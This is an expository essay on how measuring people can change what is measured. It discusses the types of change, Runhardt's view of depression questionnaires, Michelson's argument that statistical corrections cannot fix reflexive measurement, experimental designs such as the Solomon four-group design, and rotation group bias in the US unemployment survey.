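An earlier question may also change how honest a person thinks a politician must be to count as "honest", without changing their opinion of Clinton. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski and colleagues distinguished this kind of change from a change in the thing measured. *Reactivity in measuring depression* (Runhardt 2021) applies their terms to people's reactions to being measured.

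*Alpha change* is a change in the state itself. For example, after an interview about fitness, someone starts walking 4,900 steps a day instead of 3,000, and their phone counts the steps the same way throughout.

*Beta change* is a change in how someone uses a rating scale. A survey might prompt a woman with breast cancer to think about patients who are worse off. She might then rate her quality of life at 7 out of 10 rather than 5, although nothing else in her life has changed.

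*Gamma change* is a change in what a person takes the concept to mean. The same woman might decide that quality of life is about time with her family rather than the energy to work, and rate it on that basis.

All three kinds of change can happen without measurement, for instance because of a new job or a serious illness. When measurement causes them, only alpha change fits easily into the Y(0) and Y(1) notation. Beta change resembles a reporting error, because the person gives the same life a different score. With gamma change, subtracting Y(0) from Y(1) no longer makes sense, because the two numbers measure different things.

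These changes are hard to tell apart in practice. Thinking about sicker patients may really make the woman feel better, which would be alpha change, and a rise from 5 to 7 looks the same either way.

### Runhardt's case for legitimate redefinition

Runhardt's main example is the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that doctors use to assess depression. It asks how often in the past two weeks the patient has been bothered by nine symptoms, including poor sleep, tiredness and little pleasure in doing things. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of up to 27. A total of 5 to 9 counts as mild depression and 10 to 14 as moderate.

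Carina Marsay and colleagues interviewed pregnant women in South Africa about their mental health in the second trimester and again in the third. Many women reported less depression the second time and partly credited the first interview. Some had since sought support from others, which could have changed how depressed they were. Others said they understood their feelings better, which might have changed how they answered. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the interview.

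Runhardt argues that some changes in the scale or the concept are *legitimate*, meaning they do not make the measurement less accurate. Researchers should look for and study these changes but not correct for them, because correcting for them would override the respondent's authority over how to understand her own condition.

Whether a change is legitimate depends on what depression is. If it is a disease with a single underlying essence, only one definition is correct, and a patient who adopts another makes her score less accurate. If it is purely a social construction, any definition her community accepts will do. Runhardt finds both views too extreme and prefers two that lie between them. According to Jerome Wakefield and Allan Horwitz, a mental disorder is a harmful breakdown of some natural system, and what counts as harm depends partly on social values. According to Kenneth Kendler,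 Peter Zachar and Carl Craver, mental disorders are loose clusters of symptoms and causes without sharp boundaries. Runhardt thinks these two intermediate views allow several acceptable definitions, as long as the definitions fit the biological and other causal facts.

People can redefine some symptoms more freely than others. A motion sensor on the wrist can estimate how long someone takes to fall asleep, and that time doesn't change when the person adopts a new idea of what "trouble falling asleep" means. But there is no such check on whether a loss of pleasure has *bothered* someone. Runhardt imagines a woman who says in her first interview that it hasn't bothered her. The interview makes her more aware of her state of mind, and she gives a higher score the next time. Runhardt considers both answers accurate.

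This example is ambiguous. Runhardt supports it with the philosopher Daniel Haybron's argument that people are often poor judges of their own feelings, and adds that the woman may have been equally depressed both times. But if she had overlooked her own unhappiness, it is more natural to say that her first answer was wrong and the interview helped her correct it. Runhardt could reply that the question is about being bothered, and that something the woman had not noticed did not bother her. That would defend her first answer, but not her total score as a measure of how depressed she was.

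### Who decides which redefinitions count

A more general objection is that Runhardt's argument does not settle who has the final say. Suppose two pregnant women are equally tired and sleep equally badly, and both score 9. After the interview, one concludes that this is normal in pregnancy and scores 6 the next time, while the other concludes that it is a sign of illness and scores 12. The biological facts are the same for both, so they can't show that either woman is mistaken. Yet a clinic that offers treatment at scores of 10 or higher would treat only the second woman.

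Runhardt says that a respondent's redefinition is not legitimate if researchers can show that it conflicts with the biological or causal facts. This gives researchers a veto, and because they also choose the theory of depression that determines which facts matter, respondents have authority only within the limits of that theory. But the causes of depression are complicated and poorly understood, so researchers will rarely be able to use the veto with much confidence.

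The best answer probably depends on what the score is for. If a doctor wants to know what troubles a patient, the patient's present understanding should count heavily. If a clinic wants to treat the people who need it most, or a trial compares patients before and after a drug, the scores have to mean the same thing each time. Runhardt accepts that earlier and later scores can't be compared if the concept has changed between them, and that anyone interpreting a series of scores has to find out whether it has. If it has, an accurate score on each occasion is not enough to show whether the patient has improved.

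In a "then-test", researchers look for such a change by asking people at the second interview to rate their earlier state again. If a patient scored 8 in May and 11 in July, she seems to have got worse. But if in July she rates her May state as 13, she has improved by 2 points by her present standard. The method relies on memory, and people who expect to have improved may remember the past as worse than it was.

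The same question arises for race in the census, where the form partly records how people see themselves. Suppose a woman has always ticked one box, and a new form that asks about her family's origins leads her to tick two. It would be odd for the census office to change her answer back. But a researcher studying discrimination in hiring needs to know how employers see her, and she has no special authority on that.

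## Why statistical correction may not be enough

Researchers usually begin to suspect that a survey has influenced its respondents only after the interviews are over. They can still adjust the data using several statistical methods, but Michelson argued in 2022 that no purely statistical technique can ultimately solve the problem when a measurement is reflexive. The usual corrections all work under certain assumptions, so the dispute is about whether researchers can know that those assumptions hold.

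### What the usual corrections assume

The simplest correction is to subtract a systematic error. Suppose a polling company finds that its telephone polls overstate the president's approval by 4 points. If its next poll gives 49%, the company reports 45%. This correction assumes that the error is still 4 points. In the 2023 essay, Michelson points out that it also assumes the instrument shifts the average answer without otherwise changing the distribution.

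A validation sample allows a more careful correction. This is a smaller group for which researchers have both the survey answers and a more trustworthy source, such as medical records. Suppose 65% of people in a survey say they had a vaccination. In the validation sample, 5% of vaccinated people said they had not had it, and 20% of unvaccinated people said they had. Call these error rates m (for missed) and f (for false). If the true share of vaccinated people is p, then

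share saying yes = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (share saying yes − f) ÷ (1 − m − f).

Here that is (65% − 20%) ÷ 75%, or 60%.

In *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2012) uses the same calculation to correct estimates of causal effects when researchers have recorded a background factor with error. Pearl warns that accurate measurement is still necessary. The correction makes estimates noisier. In this example, each point of random error in the 65% becomes 1.3 points in the corrected share. And if the assumed error rates are wrong, a larger sample will not fix the result. If f were really 10%, the true share would be about 65%, not 60%.

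The people in the validation sample also answered the survey, so their medical records show what they did after an interviewer had asked them about vaccination. The correction removes the reporting error, e, and recovers Y(1), but it does not remove the change in behaviour caused by being asked, Y(1) − Y(0).

Weighting adjusts for people who do not respond. Suppose a town has equal numbers of younger and older adults, and 50% of the younger and 80% of the older adults are vaccinated, so overall uptake is 65%. If 20 younger and 80 older people respond to a survey, 74 of the 100 will be vaccinated. Giving each younger person four times the weight of each older person brings the estimate back to 65%. This assumes that, within each age group, the people who respond are like those who don't, which is often close enough to true for weighting to help. In *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*,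 von Glasenapp (2025) compared German surveys about COVID-19 vaccination with official figures and found that weights generally made the estimates more accurate.

Weighting fails when people stay away for a reason that researchers have not recorded. Schomaker (2020), in *Regression and Causality*, imagines a survey in which people under stress are less likely to take part. Heart disease is one cause of their stress, so those who take part are also less likely to die in the following year. Researchers could remove this bias if they knew who had heart disease. But in a survey about immigration status, the status itself may keep people away, and researchers can't look it up. If a frightened group stays away completely, as Michelson suggests some Hispanic subgroups may have done in the 2020 census, researchers have no responses from that group to weight.

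Robust estimation limits the damage that a small share of bad answers can do. In Huber's contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the data follow the distribution

F(t) = (1 − ε)P(t) + εQ(t).

F(t) is the probability that an answer is t or lower. P is the distribution that researchers expect, Q is unknown and could be almost any distribution, and ε is the share of answers that come from Q. The aim is to find estimators that work tolerably well whatever Q is. The median is a simple example. Suppose five people walk for 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 minutes a day, and a typing error turns the 40 into 400. The mean rises from 30 to 102, while the median stays at 30.

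However, people's reactions to a survey may not produce outliers the way typing errors do. If questions about walking lead all five people to walk ten minutes longer, the median rises to 40 and no answer stands out. Even if few people react, they can all react in the same direction. If P is a normal distribution and 10% of the answers come from Q, the median can be wrong by up to 0.14 standard deviations, however large the sample is. That is more than twice the average effect of health questions on behaviour in the review by Miles and colleagues. The method can't help with yes-or-no answers, because neither answer is an outlier.

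Michelson accepts that robust methods often outperform the alternatives, but considers Huber's model "at best" a stopgap because it leaves out the instrument's effect on people.

### Two explanations for the same survey

Suppose a survey finds that 60% of people were vaccinated, and that everyone answered honestly. The survey may have influenced nobody, in which case 60% would have been vaccinated anyway. Or perhaps only 50% would have been vaccinated without the survey, and asking about vaccination raised the figure by ten percentage points.

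| | Average Y(0) | Average Y(1) | Uptake in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking influenced nobody | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Asking added ten points | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The data are identical in both worlds, so they don't support one explanation over the other. Someone who considered the two worlds equally likely before the survey should still do so afterwards. Subtracting ten points gives the right answer only in the second world, and the researcher can't tell from the survey which world this is.

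More interviews of the same kind would not help. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 63% with 1,000 people and from 59.7% to 60.3% with 100,000. Both intervals exclude 50%, the value of Y(0) in the second world.

A large survey can be less accurate than a small one. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, two surveys in India overstated how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine between May and September 2021. The larger one, with a median sample of 25,000, was too high by 37 percentage points on average. The smaller one, with a median of 2,700, was too high by 14 points. The larger survey did not use a random sample, so much of its error probably came from who took part rather than from any reaction to the questions.

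Statisticians call this a problem of identification rather than estimation. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value. Schomaker stresses that whether data identify a causal effect depends on how the data came about, and that settling this requires a model that summarizes what is known about the subject. In the vaccination example, the ten points are the causal effect of asking, and the survey includes only people who were asked.

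Assumptions can narrow the range. If asking never discourages anyone, Y(0) is at most 60%. If asking also changes the behaviour of no more than 5% of people, Y(0) is between 55% and 60%. A researcher could honestly report that range, but both assumptions are about how people react to the survey, and they have to be justified by something other than the survey data.

### When the average is right and the distribution is wrong

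Now suppose researchers have somehow learned the average effect of asking. Subtracting it restores the average but may not restore anything else.

Imagine 100 people, of whom 50 do no exercise and 50 exercise for 100 minutes a week. A survey about fitness prompts half of the inactive people to start exercising for 40 minutes a week. It has no effect on anyone else, and everyone reports their exercise correctly. The average rises from 50 minutes to 60, so the researchers subtract 10 minutes from each answer.

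| | Without the survey | After the survey | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 inactive people whom the survey does not affect | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 25 inactive people whom the survey prompts to exercise | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| 50 active people | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 50 | 42 | 42 |

The corrected average is exactly right, but 25 people now have negative exercise times, and the corrected times vary less than the true ones. If a health service planning a programme for inactive people counted everyone below 20 minutes as inactive, it would find 25 people instead of 50 and plan for half the actual number.

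Michelson makes the more general point that a measurement may change the variance of the answers, how lopsided they are, or even the type of distribution they follow, and that subtracting a constant corrects none of these changes. The objection has less force for yes-or-no outcomes, because the average determines the whole distribution. If 60% of people had a vaccination, 40% did not. Subtracting the right number of points from the flu trial's 77.3% would give the correct overall rate, although it would not show which patients had the jab because of the questionnaire.

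### The argument in four steps

Michelson does not set the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. A statistical correction removes an estimate of the instrument's effect from the data.
2. An estimate from one case is right for another only if the effect is the same in both.
3. Reflexive effects vary with what people know, what they want and what researchers have already asked them.
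4. Only a theory of the instrument can show when the effect will be the same.

So researchers who lack such a theory have no good reason to trust a correction in a new case. This is a weaker claim than saying that statistical corrections fail, since a correction can be accurate even if nobody has a good reason to expect it. By 2023 Michelson also accepted that corrections are sometimes appropriate and that a uniform shift is a reasonable assumption in many settings. In the later essay, Michelson insists only that corrections can't replace an understanding of how measuring changes the distribution.

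### Better models and official records

Statisticians can adjust different people's answers by different amounts. If researchers in the exercise example knew from a comparable group without a survey that half of people do nothing and half exercise for 100 minutes, they could change the lowest 50 answers to 0 and the highest 50 to 100. This would restore the whole distribution, even if they didn't know why the survey had prompted anyone to exercise. Michelson's objection about variance and shape therefore applies to the crude correction of subtracting the same number from everyone, not to statistics in general. But the more detailed correction needs more information about unmeasured people, and it could be wrong in more ways in another town, where the survey might prompt different people to exercise.

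Official records can sometimes supply the missing information. Unlike a validation sample, they may cover everyone, including the great majority whom no survey has contacted. Germany's official vaccination rate, for example, was the number of first doses divided by the population. If the records are accurate, this rate is close to the average Y(0), because surveys reached only a small fraction of the country. The gap between a survey's estimate and the official rate then includes the combined effects of changes in behaviour, false answers and non-response.

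This is a good answer to the two-worlds problem when such records exist. But researchers who have official figures for the place and time they care about don't need a survey to find the vaccination rate. They need a correction mostly when the records cover some other place or time, and then they have to assume that the survey's error is the same in both.

Correcting surveys based on the errors of earlier ones can go badly wrong, as von Glasenapp's comparison with official vaccination figures shows. It included 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59 from 2021 and 2022. Among the eight that began between February and June 2021, seven put the vaccination rate too low, and the median size of the error was 2.6 percentage points. Among the 26 later surveys, 23 put it too high, and the median error was 10.8 points. An analyst who adjusted the later figures upwards because the early ones were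 too low would have made most of them worse. For people aged 60 and over, all ten early surveys were too low and 29 of the 40 later ones too high. The official figures may also contain errors, and if they missed some vaccinations, the later surveys were less wrong than they seem.

A constant tendency to misreport could not have produced this pattern by itself. With the error rates m and f from the validation example, the survey's error is

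share saying yes − p = f − (m + f) × p.

So if m and f stay the same, the error falls as the vaccination rate rises. If 10% of unvaccinated people claim to be vaccinated and 5% of vaccinated people deny it, a survey's estimate will be 7 points too high when the true rate is 20%, and 2 points too low when it is 80%. In the German surveys, the error rose instead. Either people's willingness to answer truthfully had changed, or different kinds of people were taking part, or the later surveys worked differently from the early ones. The comparison doesn't show how much each mattered, and some of the error may not have come from people's reactions to the surveys.

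### Can anyone be primed twice?

Michelson thinks reflexive effects vary mainly because people learn from questions. The 2022 essay compares two versions of a survey question for Americans. The plain version is "What is your opinion of George W. Bush's presidency?", with four answers from "Strongly Disapprove" to "Strongly Approve". The other version puts the same question after a statement that Bush invaded Iraq in 2003 and that over half a million Iraqi civilians died as a result. Survey researchers call this priming, because the statement may alter what people think before they answer.

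Systematic error is supposed to recur whenever someone uses the instrument in the same way on the same case. Michelson argues that this can't happen here, because a person who has read the preamble has learned something. Suppose a woman thought there was a 50% chance that so many civilians had died, and the preamble raises this to 90%. Reading the same sentence a week later gives her no further reason to change her mind. Asking her the second question again would therefore not repeat its original effect, and subtracting that effect from her second answer would make no sense.

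That is convincing for a survey that returns to the same people, but much less so for one that questions new people each time. Suppose a pollster gives each version to a random half of 1,000 people, and finds that 40% approve after the plain question and 33% after the preamble. If another 1,000 people produce a similar gap the following week, the preamble has a stable average effect of about −7 points, even though nobody has answered twice. Engineers rely on the same reasoning when they crash-test a car. They can't repeat the test on that car, but they can crash another of the same model.

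Michelson writes that social scientists can never use an instrument in the same way on the same case. That may be true if "the same case" means the same person with the same knowledge, but a pollster needs only another random sample from the same population.

The preamble's effect can also change as the population learns. If newspapers report the death toll for months, most people will already know the information in the preamble, and its effect might shrink to −2 points. A pollster who still adds 7 points to compensate would then get an approval rate 5 points higher than with the plain question. Michelson is right that a correction for one question can't simply be applied to another, since the 7-point figure doesn't measure the effect of a different preamble, such as one about tax cuts.

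The comparison also leaves out any effect that the two versions share. Even the plain question may lead people to form an opinion of Bush, so adding back the 7 points would not necessarily recover what they thought before the interview.

### Reactions that stay the same, or nearly so

Effects that depend on people's awareness and learning can still be predictable. Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, argues that philosophers should worry about fragility instead of reflexivity. A relation is fragile if researchers can't predict when it will hold. Dogs are an example of reflexivity without fragility. Over perhaps 15,000 years, people's ideas about dogs have changed what dogs are, because people bred them to be tame, to herd and to hunt. Yet breeders can roughly predict the results, and biologists can explain them with ordinary evolutionary theory.

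Northcott's contrasting example is schizophrenia, based on Ian Hacking's history of the diagnosis. In the early twentieth century, doctors regarded hearing voices as a minor symptom that many conditions shared, so patients had little reason to hide it. More of them reported it, and about thirty years later a standard list made hallucinations the main symptom. After the Second World War, patients wanted to avoid the diagnosis and became less willing to mention voices. A correction estimated in the 1930s for how often patients concealed voices would have been out of date by the 1950s. This supports Michelson's claim that reflexive effects can vary, though the dog example shows that they don't always.

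The effect also doesn't have to be constant for a correction to be useful. A correction in the right direction brings the estimate closer to the truth whenever the real effect is more than half the size of the correction. Suppose similar surveys raise some behaviour by 1 point half the time and by 5 points the other half, and researchers always subtract 3. Every estimate will be off by 2 points. Without the correction, half would be off by 1 point and half by 5, for an average of 3. The correction makes half of the estimates worse, but it is still worth making if a new survey is equally likely to be of either kind.

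Many effects are small enough that researchers could reasonably ignore them, as Michelson also accepts. If similar surveys have never moved an outcome by more than 2 points, the difference between 60% and 58% may not affect any decision. But researchers can't assume that an effect they haven't measured is small, and they may even get its direction wrong, as they easily could have with the Dutch questions about retirement.

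### Success without a theory

The weakest step in Michelson's argument is the claim that only a theory of the instrument can show when its effect will stay the same, because repeated success might also show this. If a correction has worked in twenty towns, with different interviewers and in different years, that is a good reason to expect it to work in another, even if nobody knows why people react to the survey. Similarly, physicists trusted the bubble chamber while they had the wrong theory of how its bubbles formed.

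Northcott explains that success elsewhere counts as evidence only if the relation is stable. Astronomers can apply Newton's theory of gravity to a newly discovered moon because gravity works there as it does elsewhere. But if a child is carrying a toy moon around a toy planet, two orbits are weak evidence that there will be a third, because the child may get bored or be called to dinner. Twenty successful corrections are some evidence of stability, particularly if the towns differed in ways that could have mattered. Eight German surveys within five months were not enough, because the vaccination campaign was changing so quickly.

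Michelson could reply that judging which differences matter already takes some theory, which is true if "theory" is defined broadly. The 2022 essay does define it broadly, treating researchers' everyday intuitions about survey respondents as "proto-theoretical" knowledge. If such intuitions are enough, most competent pollsters already have a theory of their instruments and would need to do little new to satisfy Michelson's argument. They would need to do more if a theory had to describe the mechanism by which a question changes people, but then a correction could be justified without a theory.

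Northcott's work also suggests that a theory may not be enough. Ecologists know many reasons why a plant might invade a new area. For example, it may have left behind the microbes that attacked it at home. But they can't reliably predict which invasions will succeed, because they can't tell in advance which mechanisms will matter in a particular place. Northcott concludes that researchers then have to investigate each situation locally. The question-behaviour effect may be similar, since no single mechanism fits all the experiments. A researcher who knew all the theories about it might still learn more from comparing people who got the questionnaire with people who didn't.

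Unlike a record of successful corrections, a good theory can suggest how to prevent the problem. Northcott gives the example of bank runs. Customers withdraw their money because they fear losing it, so governments can prevent a run by guaranteeing deposits. Someone who knew only how much money customers usually withdraw after a rumour could predict the damage but would not know how to stop it.

### Statistical or causal?

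All of this assumes that one can tell a statistical correction from a causal model, and Pearl gives reasons to doubt it. The validation method needs only two error rates and some algebra, but Pearl argues that choosing which rates to estimate involves a causal judgement. For example, researchers estimate the chance that a vaccinated person says so, rather than the chance that a person who says so is vaccinated, because they expect the first to carry over better to new situations. (Pearl's discussion is abstract, and vaccination is only an illustration.)

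Suppose again that 5% of vaccinated people deny it and 10% of unvaccinated people claim to be vaccinated. These error rates may stay the same as a vaccination campaign proceeds, but the chance that someone who says yes is really vaccinated rises from 70% when uptake is 20% to 97% when uptake is 80%. This is because people's vaccination status affects their answers, and not the reverse. A statistician who carries over the error rates because they are more stable is relying on this causal order, even if it doesn't appear in the published formula. Pearl concludes that researchers working on measurement error have been doing causal inference "unwittingly".

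The standard formula assumes that the true value affects the recorded one, but that measuring does not affect the true value. If answering the questionnaire leads people to get vaccinated, that assumption fails, and no choice of m and f can represent the effect.

The most direct challenge to Michelson comes from Cejka, who discusses reflexive predictions rather than measurements. Kopec argued in 2011 that philosophers were too quick to dismiss such predictions as a minor or easily avoided problem. Cejka agrees that they can change how strongly an observation supports a theory, but considers this a technical problem rather than a special difficulty for social science methods. On this view, reflexivity is a statistical bias that standard econometric methods can in principle remove.

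Suppose a theory predicts that 63% of people will vote. Turnout would have been 60%, but publishing the prediction raises it to 63%, so the theory seems right when it is not. If researchers can estimate the 3-point effect of publication, they can subtract it and discover the mistake.

Cejka is right that this is a bias in the ordinary sense, and so is the effect of a reflexive measurement when the target is the average of Y(0). But we can know that it is a bias without knowing how large it is. Michelson replied in 2023 that such corrections are sometimes appropriate, and added in a footnote that it is not easy to find out whether the estimate of the error is itself free of reflexive bias. In the turnout example, asking voters whether the prediction influenced them would be another measurement, and they might react to that too.

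Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what counts as statistics. Treurniet, for example, used a lottery to estimate a survey's effect on Kenyan farmers, without needing a theory of why the questions affected them. If this is a statistical method, Michelson's 2022 claim was too strong, but if it is a causal one, Cejka and Michelson may largely agree about what researchers should do. Either way, the estimate applies to that survey and those farmers. Predicting the effect of a shorter questionnaire, or one about fertiliser, would require another lottery or some understanding of why the original questions affected the farmers.

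## Experiments and causal models that isolate the effect of measuring

Connecting a voltmeter to a weak source lowers the voltage the meter is there to measure. Suppose a source has 10 volts across its terminals when nothing is connected to it, and an internal resistance of 1 megohm (a million ohms). A meter with a resistance of 10 megohms draws a small current, and the voltage divides between the two resistances in proportion to their size. The meter therefore reads

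10 volts × 10 ÷ (10 + 1) = 9.09 volts.

The meter is accurate, because there are 9.09 volts across the terminals while it is connected. Y(0) is 10, Y(1) is 9.09 and e is zero. An electrician who knows both resistances can multiply the reading by 11/10 to recover the 10 volts.

Someone who knew only that the meter read 0.91 volts too low on this source could correct the reading by adding 0.91. But on a 10-volt source with an internal resistance of 0.1 megohms, the meter reads 9.90 volts, and adding 0.91 would give 10.81. The circuit law gives the right answer for both sources because it includes internal resistance, which differs between them.

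An electrician who doesn't know the internal resistance can still use the law to find the undisturbed voltage, by disturbing the source more and taking a second reading. Connecting a 10-megohm resistor alongside the meter halves the combined resistance to 5 megohms, and the reading on the first source drops to 8.33 volts. Only an undisturbed voltage of 10 volts and an internal resistance of 1 megohm fit both readings.

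Nobody has a law like this for questionnaires, but a well-chosen comparison can still isolate what a questionnaire does.

### Which comparison isolates which effect

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. In a survey about vaccination, an arrow runs from people's vaccination status to their answers, which is why the answers are evidence of that status. If the survey is reflexive, another arrow may run from being asked to vaccination status, and its effect is the change in the phenomenon, Y(1) − Y(0). Other arrows may run from being asked to the answer itself, which contributes to e, and to whether the person answers at all.

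An ordinary survey cannot separate these effects, which is why two different explanations could fit the same 60% vaccination rate.

Researchers can isolate the effect of asking on vaccination by randomly choosing whom to ask and taking everyone's outcome from records, as in the flu trial and the field experiments by Zwane and colleagues.

To isolate the effect of measuring on people's answers, researchers can randomly vary who asks, or how, about a fact that the survey can no longer change, as the study of university graduates did with past grades. Comparing answers with records shows how much people misreport, but some of that is ordinary forgetting rather than a reaction to the interviewer.

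A common shortcut mixes an interview's effect on behavior with its effect on later answers. Suppose researchers interview a random half of a sample in January and everyone in June. In June, 64% of those interviewed in January say they exercise, compared with 60% of the others. Apart from chance, the January interview caused the 4-point difference, but it may have led people to exercise more or only to say that they do.

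### The Solomon four-group design

In a trial of a treatment, researchers usually care more about the difference the treatment makes than about the average outcome, so they need to know whether measuring people at the start changes that difference. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design to test this. Researchers randomly divide participants into four groups, which get both the treatment and a baseline measurement, only the treatment, only the measurement, or neither. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* (Miles, Elbourne and colleagues, 2018) describes the design as a possible but expensive solution.

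Here are invented results for a programme that encourages walking, in average minutes walked per week:

| | Baseline questionnaire | No baseline questionnaire | Effect of the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking programme | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| No programme | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Effect of the programme | 25 | 35 | −10 |

An ordinary trial, which gives everyone the questionnaire, would find that the programme adds 25 minutes. If a health service offered the programme without the questionnaire, it would add 35. The questionnaire makes the programme look less effective because it already gets some people in the comparison group walking. If the questionnaire had added 15 minutes in both groups, the ordinary trial would have found the correct 35 minutes, even though both groups walked more than they would have without it.

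The −10 in the corner is an interaction, or a difference between two differences, which is hard to estimate. If the standard deviation is 100 minutes, a simple trial needs about 260 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 35 minutes. An interaction of 10 minutes needs about 12,500 people for the same chance. This helps explain why a review cited in the 2018 paper found only ten studies with a Solomon design, too few of which were good enough to settle whether baseline measurements bias trials.

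The design also isolates only the effect of the baseline measurement. If everyone wears a visible step counter at the end, all four groups may walk more that week. Researchers can avoid this if they have a record of the outcome that would exist without the study.

### When a control group is enough

*Reactivity in social scientific experiments* (Jiménez-Buedo, 2021) gives a general account of when reactivity undermines an experiment. It builds on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, in which X causes Y if a suitable intervention on X would change Y. Ideally, the intervention affects Y only through X. Reactivity is an unintended by-product in which the intervention also affects people's behaviour through their awareness of being studied.

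The main example is the dictator game, in which an experimenter gives money to one player, who decides how much to share with another. On average, players give away about 20%. Researchers often change one detail to see whether it affects generosity. For instance, Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler had some people play with a picture of a pair of eyes in the room.

Being studied might make players nervous, so that they sit up straighter. Jiménez-Buedo calls this *benign* reactivity, because posture has no effect on how much they give. If nervousness makes them more generous, the reactivity is *malignant*.

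A control group can remove even a malignant effect, but only if the effect is the same in both groups. Suppose people give 20% in the ordinary game and 30% in a version where the money goes to a charity. If the wish to impress the experimenter adds 5 points in each version, it cancels out, and the charity accounts for the full 10-point difference. But mentioning a charity may make it more obvious that the study is about generosity. If the wish to impress then adds 9 points in the charity version and still adds 5 in the ordinary game, the charity itself accounts for only 6 of the 10 points. Jiménez-Buedo calls reactivity *idiosyncratic* when it differs between versions in this way.

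Drug trials have a similar problem with placebo effects, since patients may feel better because they expect to. The usual solution is to give the control group an identical-looking pill without the active ingredient. As long as patients can't tell which pill they have, both groups should have the same expectations, and subtracting one group's result from the other's removes the placebo effect. Experimenters can't disguise a social cue this way, because players have to notice the charity for it to affect them, and once they notice it they may see the whole game differently.

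The contrast is partly a matter of degree, because side effects can reveal who is taking the real drug. Jiménez-Buedo therefore makes the comparison depend on successful blinding.

The economist Daniel Zizzo had proposed a different test, which treats participants' efforts to do what the experimenter wants as a serious problem only if they correctly guess the study's purpose. Jiménez-Buedo objects that economists often pay participants so that they understand what they are supposed to do, such as earn as much as possible. This is a good objection, and a better test is whether both groups react in the same way, because researchers draw their conclusion from comparing the groups.

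It is also harder to apply. A Solomon design can reveal idiosyncratic reactions to a baseline questionnaire because researchers can leave the questionnaire out, but they can't run a laboratory game without the laboratory. Jiménez-Buedo shows that researchers should not simply assume equal reactions, but does not show how often the reactions differ or by how much.

### Guidance for health trials

*Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) gives health researchers 14 recommendations for addressing these concerns. Britain's Medical Research Council and National Institute for Health Research funded the project, called MERIT. Its longer report, *Reducing bias in trials from reactions to measurement*, found no earlier guidance on the subject.

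They describe six ways in which measuring people can bias a trial. The most direct is to measure one group more than the other, for example by asking only the treated patients to log their symptoms in an app. Measurement can also give the control group part of the treatment. If a walking programme hands out pedometers, and researchers also use them to count the control group's steps, both groups can monitor themselves. Measurement may also bring people close to a ceiling. If people will eat at most five portions of fruit and vegetables a day, and keeping a food diary has already brought them up to four and a half, a diet programme can add at most half a portion.

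The remaining routes are less obvious. A measurement may work through the same mechanism as the treatment, or make people more receptive to it. Frequent blood tests may lead doctors to give one group more attention. A burdensome questionnaire may cause more people to drop out of one group than the other.

Several of the recommendations avoid the reaction instead of estimating it. Researchers can take outcomes from routine health records, or ask only some participants about their attitudes and intentions. They can use sealed pedometers, which hide the step count from the wearer. French and colleagues cite evidence that sealed pedometers described to participants as "posture monitors" did not make people walk more, though they warn that withholding this information needs ethical justification. Researchers can also run a large trial with no baseline measurement and rely on randomisation alone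 to make the groups comparable.

They also recommend measuring every group in the same way. Jiménez-Buedo's argument implies that this is not always enough. French and colleagues add that measuring as little as possible usually causes the fewest problems.

Trial designers often draw up a *logic model*, which sets out how a treatment should lead to its intended result. French and colleagues suggest adding the ways measurements might affect participants. This suggestion is close to Michelson's demand for a causal model of the instrument. But they expect the bias to be small in many trials and don't think every trial needs a detailed investigation. They would reserve the Solomon design for trials with several warning signs, such as repeated self-reports about a behaviour that the treatment also targets.

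That seems proportionate. Health programmes often change behaviour by only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.06 from questionnaires could distort the comparison if it occurred in only one group, but not if it occurred equally in both. The guidance rests largely on expert judgement. The MERIT team names the shortage of good studies as its main limitation, and nobody has shown by experiment how much bias the recommendations prevent.

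### Qualitative research without a control group

An anthropologist who spends a year in a village usually can't compare it with an identical village that no one is studying. Julie Zahle has proposed a standard for such research, which Marchionni and colleagues summarise. Good data should be *reactivity transparent*, though they need not be free of reactivity. This means that the researcher combines them with true assumptions about whether people reacted and, if so, how the reaction changed their behaviour or its causes.

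Suppose a teacher is unusually patient while a researcher sits at the back of the classroom. The researcher would be wrong to treat this as everyday behaviour, but if they know that the teacher is putting on a good lesson for a visitor, the researcher's notes are evidence of what the teacher thinks good teaching looks like.

The proposal's weak point is that it needs the researcher's assumptions to be true, which can be hard to confirm. The researcher could ask pupils whether lessons are normally like this, or see whether the teacher's patience wears off after a few weeks. But the pupils may also want to make a good impression, and the teacher may become less patient because exams are approaching. Zahle accepts that researchers can't always confirm their assumptions. When they can't, they may know that their data are informative without knowing what the data are informative about.

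### The US unemployment rate

The Current Population Survey, which produces the official US unemployment rate, combines most of these difficulties. The Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, sampling about 60,000 households a month. Interviewers try to reach each household every month for four months, stop for eight months, and then try again for another four. In any month, about an eighth of the sample is due for each of the eight interviews.

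The US Current Population Survey comes close to a randomised experiment on repeated interviewing. Each of its eight rotation groups should represent the whole country, so apart from chance they should all show the same unemployment rate. *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2014) reports that in the first half of 2014 the rate was 7.5% in the group at its first interview and 6.1% in the group at its last. The official rate was 6.5%. *Measuring Labor-Force Participation and the Incidence and Duration of Unemployment* (Ahn and Hamilton, 2019) reports average rates of 6.7% at the first interview and 5.8% at the last for July 2001 to December 2020. The share of adults who were working or looking for work also fell between the first and last interviews, from 65.7% to 64.0%.

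Economists call these differences rotation group bias. One possible cause is panel conditioning, in which taking part in earlier rounds changes people's behaviour or answers. Another is that different kinds of people respond at different interviews.

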